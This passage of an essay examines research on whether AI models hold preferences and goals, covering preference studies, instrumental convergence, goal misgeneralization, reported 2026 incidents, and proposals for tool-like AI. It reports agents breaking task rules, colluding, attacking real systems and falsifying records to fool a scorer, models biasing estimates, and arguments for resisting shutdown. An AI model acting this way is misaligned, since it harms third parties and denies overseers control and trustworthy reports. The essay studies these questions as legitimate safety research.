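where Φ turns a distance on the scale into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The more capable a model was, the better a scale of this kind predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

More capable models also gave more consistent answers about gambles, valuing each gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

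Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody trained GPT-4o to hold these views. The researchers concluded that value systems "emerge in a meaningful sense".

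### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of lives came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o picked it for every pair of countries.

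This result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a settled view of what each nationality is worth. Saying that the model leans one way when it can't abstain is a much weaker claim than saying it values Americans less. But the neutral answer may not be the model's real view, since developers may well have trained it to call all lives equal. A tendency that appears only in forced choices could also matter when a system has to choose, for example which of two patients a single ambulance should reach first.

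Khan and colleagues found that other small changes had large effects too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differed between countries. Asking a model to explain itself before rating a job applicant's cover letter also changed some ratings considerably.

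Wording also affects models' shopping decisions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt stressed pleasure as when it stressed usefulness. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest, though it raised premium choices by 36%.

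People respond to such cues too, and nobody concludes that they have no preferences. Someone who usually looks for bargains may want a treat on holiday. An answer that changes with something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, does count against a preference. The survey results are therefore stronger evidence than the shopping results that the models lack preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

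In most of these experiments, the model's answer has no consequences. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 newer models from ten companies do the tasks the models chose. Economists call choices with consequences *revealed preferences*, because people often say they want one thing and pick another.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models chose the short version more often for tedious jobs, even when the creative jobs required the same amount of text, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy,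 since the model avoids the awkward answer without flattering anyone.

The newer models partly confirmed the trend that Mazeika and colleagues had reported. More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. But several weaker models strongly tended to pick the first option, or the second, whatever it was. When the researchers excluded these models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and for choices between professional tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer to include them, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair, but it means that part of the trend comes from better models no longer choosing by position, which is not the same as acquiring a system of values.

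Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the training objectives don't explain them. An AI company has no reason to want a model that dislikes sorting lists, since customers will pay to have lists sorted. But the researchers couldn't test versions of the models from before the later stages of training. Human writing contains many complaints about boring work, so the models may have picked up the aversion when they learned to predict text.

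### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

People make an effort to get what they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do too. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure how seven models rank outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

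For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged each pair without knowing which entry was which. The researchers made the same comparison for several other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
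| A plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that a consistent ranking isn't evidence of a desire that motivates a model.

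The last row shows that what a model's work would lead to can affect how well it does the work, since the models did worse work for the sponsor who would fund something harmful. Small differences in a model's ranking had no such effect. The models may not have believed in the sponsors, but that would not explain the contrast, because the harmful sponsor was just as fictional as the others.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found stronger effects in a different kind of test. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate, but also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In other runs the researchers swapped the two causes. The right answer is the same in both cases, so any consistent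 difference between the estimates must come from the bet.

Most models' estimates favored the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest figure. In a similar run, a Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

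The same researchers told models that a user was thinking of investing in an AI company, and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. In another test, models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities that the same model had said it preferred in a separate conversation.

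These biases were often small, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue the same values everywhere. But in the leisure test, a preference carried over from one conversation to another against the user's wishes, as we would expect if the model had learned a goal.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In the giraffe task, the model's answer decides which cause gets the money, while in the writing competition the model would have to make a general effort that might help later. Models seem to lean towards a preferred outcome when their answer directly decides it, but they don't seem to work harder whenever that outcome is at stake. Consistent with this, models in an exploratory test by Betley and colleagues put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

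### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (Nature, 2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed another way to understand such behaviour. A model that has learned from human writing can continue the words of almost any character. Further training and the developer's instructions make it play one character most of the time, a helpful assistant. On this view, people should attribute wants and fears to the character rather than to the model that plays it, just as they attribute ambition to Macbeth rather than to the actor.

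They illustrated the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may not have settled on an object, and if someone regenerates its final answer, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers. Shkolnikov's test with ten secret options had the same result. Unlike an actor, a model may have no settled character behind its roles.

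Several experiments fit this reading. A model wrote better when it was called a "world-class" writer, but not when it was offered an outcome it ranked highly. Khan and colleagues found that models judged the same cover letters differently when told to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Picking up the useless key also fits, because characters in games pick up keys.

Other results fit the role-play reading less well. Wang and colleagues note that an ideal helpful assistant wouldn't avoid tedious work. Claude's assistant character is supposed to be honest, so it shouldn't adjust its count of giraffe spots to help a charity. A defender could reply that the character is modelled on people, who avoid boring jobs and fool themselves about their motives. That may be true, but if any result can be explained by some character, the role-play reading no longer predicts anything.

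If a model's preferences belong to the role it is playing, they should change when the role does. A researcher could test this by having a model play a dozen different characters and looking for a preference that persists in all of them, including characters who would be unlikely to share it. Such a preference would probably belong to the model.

A model that is only playing a role can still do harm. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a system playing a character that wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wants to. If the coding agent always plays a character that satisfies the checker, then for the shop's purposes it has a learned goal.

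### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new name for the animal, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs imitated what the trainers had just signed.

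Summerfield and colleagues thought that some work on scheming was repeating these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and describing behaviour in terms that already imply a motive. Mario Giulianelli, who led the grid experiment, was a co-author. Arghal and colleagues also describe the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

The warning is about inferring AI systems' motives from their behaviour, and isn't a reason to dismiss the behaviour itself. The agents that broke out onto the internet in 2026 did escape, whatever their motives. A transcript in which Claude moves its estimate below 40 million is an anecdote, because any estimate might drift downwards. It becomes evidence when the same model's estimates go the other way after the researchers swap the causes. Comparing the grids with and without a key serves the same purpose.

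### What a model reports about itself

Suleyman objects to relying on what a model says about itself. He argues that Claude talks about itself as it does because Anthropic trained it on a constitution that encourages it to approach its own existence with curiosity and suggests that it may develop preferences, and that people then take its words as a sign that there is something there. He calls this circular reasoning and writes that Claude's uncertainty about its moral status "is not evidence of anything".

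Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 from regular service. In February 2026 the company held a "retirement interview" to learn the model's preferences. Opus 3 replied that it would like to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic set up a blog for it.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude's interests matter morally, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". It accepts much of the circularity argument, acknowledging in the constitution that training documents, including the constitution itself, distort what Claude says about consciousness, so it doesn't treat those statements as evidence. Its defence of the retirement interview therefore has to be that acting on a stated preference is an easy precaution in case the preference matters.

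Suleyman is right that a model's statement can't confirm an idea that its developers trained it to express. Likewise, if Microsoft trained a model to say it has no inner life, its saying so wouldn't be evidence that it lacks one. So his circularity argument removes one kind of evidence for consciousness but doesn't provide evidence against it.

It is a weaker objection when applied to goals. A learned goal is by definition produced by training. If Anthropic trains Claude to care about honesty and the training works, then Claude's statement that it pursues honesty is true because of the training. The remaining question is whether the training affected only what Claude says or also what it does, and the giraffe estimates suggest that the two can differ.

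Non-circular evidence would have to come from something that training didn't directly shape. Developers could leave every document about AI consciousness out of the training data and see whether the model still described an inner life. This would remove the constitution's influence, but the model could still base its descriptions on what people have written about themselves.

Another approach is to change something inside the network and see whether the model's report changes to match. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to Claude models while they were running, and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The model could not have read anywhere which concept he would pick, so a correct answer must depend on its internal state. But a model could have this ability without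 feeling anything.

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that even internal evidence can show that an AI has welfare. A person who lies on a questionnaire can't also change their stress hormones and brain scans to match. But training can shape a model's words, behaviour and internal activity at once, so agreement between them may only mean that the same training produced all three. They also point out that a measure of welfare can be wrong without causing anything else to go wrong, so the error can go unnoticed.

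The first objection is strongest when developers have trained a model to pass the test, and weaker when researchers invent the test after training. The second doesn't apply to goals in the same way, because a wrong claim about a model's goals leads to wrong predictions about what it will do. In the investment test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. A user will learn more about whether Claude favours Anthropic by asking it the same question many times, with the company's name changed in half of the trials, than by asking it whether it is biased.

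## How an assigned task can lead to goals nobody assigned

An AI system can come to pursue a goal nobody assigned in two different ways. It may pursue a further goal, such as getting more computing power, because that would help with its assigned task. Or training may have given it a different goal from the one its developers intended. Both explanations are older than today's AI agents, but they became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations.

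### A chess robot that resists being switched off

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Nobody has given the robot a wish to survive, but it can't win games while switched off, so if it is capable enough, it will try to prevent anyone from switching it off. It will also try to get more energy and computing power, since these would help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from.

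The robot has the same kind of reason to protect its goal from change. If someone changed the goal to playing draughts, there would be fewer chess wins in the future.

Omohundro's argument required the robot to pursue its goal consistently, and he thought self-improvement would make it do so. An agent with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, for example, could spend all its money travelling between them and never be better off by its own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. At the limit, it maximises expected utility, which means it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total.

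In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that some intermediate goals would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in operation, keeping present goals, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we don't normally say they have a drive to do it. On this account, a machine might protect itself without the survival instinct that Suleyman says language models lack.

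### When resisting would pay

Bostrom's argument about survival has conditions. The final goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent must be able to do more for it by staying around. Resisting must also be worth what it costs. Suppose a coding agent has a probability *p* of getting its task done if it resists a shutdown, and the task has a probability *q* of getting done if it complies, because someone else may finish it. If the finished task is worth *V* to the agent and resisting costs *C*, resisting pays only when

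(p − q) × V > C

With *p* at 0.90, *q* at 0.85 and *V* at 100, resisting gains 5, so a loss of 10 from resisting is enough to make the agent comply. If nobody else would finish the task, *q* is 0 and resisting gains 90. Software is easy to copy, which often brings *q* close to *p*. Bostrom therefore thought that an agent able to copy itself might care little about whether any one copy survived, and more about whether its goal did.

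Giving the agent a modest goal doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake. If there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth, the fifth recount is worth almost nothing. But an agent with nothing to lose by recounting and nothing better to do will still do it, and may acquire more resources to do the sixth. If each recount had even a small downside, the agent would eventually stop.

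Critics object that the argument assumes a system that never stops maximising. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University project, describes Omohundro's systems as ones whose goals always justify the means. Real systems often behave differently. An ordinary chess program has no representation of its power supply, so it can't plan to protect it. Some of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested stopped measuring their blocks long before they had the best answer. Bostrom also notes that self-improvement may not lead to perfect consistency, because an agent that nobody exploits loses little by being inconsistent and saves some effort.

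Even an imperfect agent has some reason to remove an obstacle if it keeps trying when blocked and knows enough to see what is in the way. Developers train agents to persist because persistence is useful. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) therefore treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional. It also cites the criticism that agents with different goals may choose different intermediate strategies, and concludes that such objections change what researchers have to demonstrate but don't remove the safety concern.

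*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents put under pressure resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. Chin attributes this behavior to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation. Because the tests were adversarial, they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would do it.

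*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used more realistic, low-stakes tasks to measure how often agents working at a command line would break an instruction when doing so was useful for certain goals. The tasks varied in such things as how clear the instruction was, whether anyone was monitoring the agent and whether an honest route was open. The agents broke the instruction to serve such goals in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. A strict maximiser would probably have done so far more often. Still, 5.1% is a lot for a system that companies run millions of times, although ordinary work may give agents fewer reasons to break instructions than the benchmark did.

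### The coin at the end of the level

Training may also lead an agent to pursue an unintended goal for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

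The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, so its reward was correct throughout. The coding agent that learned to satisfy a faulty postage test had a different problem, because its scorer gave the same score to a trick as to a real repair. CoinRun shows that a correct scorer isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour on every training level, so training didn't favour the intended goal, and "reach the end" was apparently easier to learn.

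When the researchers placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, the mistake became less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level could later find them anywhere in the level.

The original agent may have had only a habit of heading right, rather than a goal. The levels always ended on that side, so a test with the exit on the left would have helped to decide. Either description predicts that the agent will go past the coin, and the developers wanted neither.

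### Rewards for going out of bounds

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes something similar in the training of a much more capable system. While investigating why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the company used AI to review the reasoning that models had written during earlier training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no option to set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

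OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common in one of those runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work together through an official tool, and they kept doing so when they had no such tool.

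Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents to learn any of this. The report is good evidence that training rewarded such behaviour and that the behaviour then increased. It is weaker evidence that the rewards caused the whole increase, because OpenAI didn't report training a comparison model without those rewards. Models also become more capable during training, which helps them find more ways to cheat.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

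The attack happened in July 2026 during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a practice program with a known flaw and had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had broken in. The instructions allowed it to use only that flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk. The roughly 1,200 agents in Suleyman's warning found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages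 and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed a scorer would read their records and fail them for it, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

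METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
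| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is close to what Bostrom predicted, since credentials and infrastructure are resources that would help with almost any task. Self-preservation is harder to find, given the self-sacrifice Suleyman described.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did on ethical grounds, and one refused to join. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

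These findings have a serious weakness. The investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long records, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely.

### Claude on the real internet

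Anthropic's models were also looking for flags when they entered real systems. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three cases, and the company's fuller assessment in September added a fourth.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the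 episode.

In July, Anthropic said that these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. It had also rerun the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

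Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence. It also found no definite cause in training, and the biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

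### Reckless pursuit or aims nobody chose

On one reading of these incidents, the agents had only the goals people gave them and pursued them recklessly. A courier who runs red lights to deliver a parcel on time cares too little about pedestrians, but he doesn't have a second goal of endangering them. Anthropic's assessment fits this reading, and so does the description in OpenAI's technical report of the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the tests. Shkolnikov would add that a strategy can be new to a task even if it is assembled from patterns in the prompt or the training data. A misleading script read aloud may deceive a listener, but the deception comes from whoever wrote it.

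This reading works fairly well for Claude, whose prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. It works less well for the agents at Hugging Face, because their assignment included a rule about how to do the task. They understood the rule and looked for ways around it, so they pursued a passing score rather than the task as OpenAI had set it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If the score also counted as assigned because OpenAI used it to measure success, so would anything else a scorer rewards, including the trick in the postage example. The word "assigned" would then no longer distinguish what people wanted from what they got.

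The other reading is that the agents were acting on goals nobody chose. The best evidence is that they helped one another. Some set up ways to send the group information about the scorer after their runs had ended, when it could no longer benefit them. One called this altruistic. Another had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance, but agreed to end its run for an experiment.

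Some of this has less striking explanations. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. And one agent abandoned an experiment because it might spoil the agent's own result. But if training instills a habit of cooperation that then leads agents into an attack nobody wanted, that habit is close to the definition of a learned goal, even if the agents didn't invent it.

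People who favour this reading often say that only the conduct matters for safety. Hugging Face did have the same intrusion to deal with whatever the agents' motives were, but motives matter more for prevention. If impossible tasks and missing limits caused the attack, solvable tasks and clear limits should nearly end such behaviour. But if training has given models a general aim of satisfying scorers, that aim should also appear in other work.

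The evidence so far is mixed on how stable these goals are. In early tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get, so the aim behind the attacks wasn't very stable. But cheating had increased during training on quite different tasks, and stronger hints of real harm did little to change what Mythos 5 did. In Anthropic's recreation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Training probably gave these models tendencies that nobody chose and whose strength depends heavily on the situation. Neither company's evidence shows a lasting plan to survive or gain power.

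### Hollow systems that coordinate

Suleyman calls AI systems "internally hollow", and in the same essay warns that the agents at Hugging Face could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". These statements are compatible if "hollow" means the systems feel nothing. Ants coordinate and sacrifice themselves whether or not they feel anything.

The statements contradict each other if "hollow" also means that only human instructions determine what the systems do. According to METR, the agents' instructions ruled out the approach they took. Suleyman is right that the agents falsified records, but METR found them only testing this on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people, though they often tried to get past automatic security checks.

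Suleyman mainly fears a future in which the same agents believe that they have feelings and that people are imprisoning them unfairly. This would be dangerous only if what a model learns about itself in training can change what it tries to do. The fear is reasonable, but it implies that training can give a system something that works like a motive. His denial that AIs have "underlying motivations" could then be true only of motives that they feel.

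## Whether AI can be built as a tool and stay one

The tool view is often a plan as well as a description. Suleyman says that AIs have no underlying motivations and must stay that way, which could be good advice even if he is wrong about current AIs. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, wants AI without goals of its own but thinks current training methods produce systems that have them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, he wrote that the agents in that summer's incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". If he is right, engineers would have to build a different kind of AI to get one without its own goals.

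### Showing the route and leaving the driving to people

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal for building AI as a tool. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ignore it or change the settings.

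In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action. The tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and people decide what to do. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a very capable AI in "tool mode" would have no reason to trick anyone.

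The steps can be separated in a coding agent, where the model writes a command and the harness carries it out. If the shop's programmer stops the harness from running commands, she has an adviser that suggests a new line 40. But anyone with access to the model can just as easily connect it to a harness that runs its commands.

Removing the second step also doesn't remove goals that training has put into the first. Karnofsky was describing software whose programmers had chosen the measure and could read it in the code, but a language model has no line of code that states one. The models that estimated giraffe spots only gave a number, yet most of them leaned towards the good cause.

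In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists other ways a tool can go wrong. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a tool's summary might omit a drawback that matters to people, or present a suggestion in the most attractive way. The tool's internal planning might also arrive at the kind of instrumental goals that make agents dangerous. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents. As people come to trust a tool more, they also check its answers less before acting on them.

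### Many small jobs instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of a superintelligence as one mind pursuing its aims and proposed *comprehensive AI services* instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. No single service needs to be able to do everything, because generality comes from the whole collection, including services that develop new AI. Drexler didn't rule out agents. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said they were useful products of such a system rather than its centre.

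The online shop could buy its repair this way. The service would receive the postage function, the failing test and ten minutes of computing time, return a corrected function, and stop. A system whose job ends in ten minutes gains little from surviving longer or acquiring more computing power, so the limits remove much of the reason to pursue such instrumental goals.

These limits don't remove a learned goal, which is stored in the weights and so is present in every run, however short. A service that has learned to satisfy the checker can add its special case well within ten minutes. Limits on each run may also fail to constrain a group of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a narrow task and a limited budget, but they worked together anyway, and some of their plans outlasted the runs that produced them. A defender of Drexler could fairly reply that these were many copies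 of general-purpose models doing the same sort of task, while he had in mind many different kinds of services. Mixing different systems might make such cooperation harder, but the systems would also need to be trained separately, because a flaw in one service that trains the others could end up in all of them.

### A predictor with no stake in its predictions

Bengio's proposal is the most ambitious, because it tries to prevent the system from learning a goal at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scientist AI that would estimate what is true without trying to bring anything about. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build it, says agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do in the world). It wants to make the system very intelligent while limiting its goal-directedness and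 affordances.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts by rewriting the training data. Suppose a customer posts on a forum that a courier charges 12 euros for three kilos. An ordinary language model learns to produce text like that. The Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that this customer wrote these words on a certain date. "The courier charges 12 euros" would be a separate statement that may be true or false. One possible explanation of the post is that the statement is true, and another is that the customer misread the price list. Likewise, a story in which a robot begs for its life would be evidence about whoever wrote it, not an example to follow.

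Next, developers would train a network, the Predictor, to answer questions with probabilities. Its target is

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *D* is the rewritten dataset and P₀ stands for the beliefs the system starts with. The right-hand side is the probability that a perfect reasoner with those starting beliefs would reach after learning everything in *D*. For hard questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely each of them is.

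Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may reward the Predictor for explaining the fixed dataset but never for what happens after people receive its answers. If the Predictor gives a shaky bank a 90% chance of collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it gives a 5% chance, they may stay and the bank may survive. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so a system rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to prefer whichever outcome was easier to bring about. Bengio and colleagues give the choice between such forecasts to a separate program with written rules that people can inspect, so the system as a whole has an assigned aim.

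That separate program also contains a guardrail, which compares the chance of a specified harm if an answer is released with the chance if it is withheld. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of harm. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second.

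### What the proof assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit in spite of the guardrail. They prove that

probability of training a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

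How much the proof shows depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

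They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is much less reassuring without independence. All 10,000 judgements come from the same weights, so one bias, such as underrating the harm flattery does, could cause most of the errors. The best reply is that the training includes questions about harm, so a network with this bias would score worse and training would tend to correct it. That correction depends on the data containing enough evidence about flattery, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would reveal the relevant dangers.

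C involves the same problem as the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations can occur, but argue that their effect should be limited when training doesn't reward consequences. They say neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, so they suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, though a search that found none would be little evidence that it is.

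Goals might also arise where the theorem doesn't apply. The paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished method. The network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which people couldn't inspect. The proof covers only a single Predictor, not several interacting or agents built on top of one.

The rule about consequences would be hard for a business to follow. Software companies normally choose between versions of a product by how well each did after release, and the rule forbids developers to choose between versions of the Predictor that way. A company that kept whichever version led the most customers to renew their subscriptions would be selecting Predictors for their effect on customers, even if no single training run rewarded that effect.

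### How far the project had got

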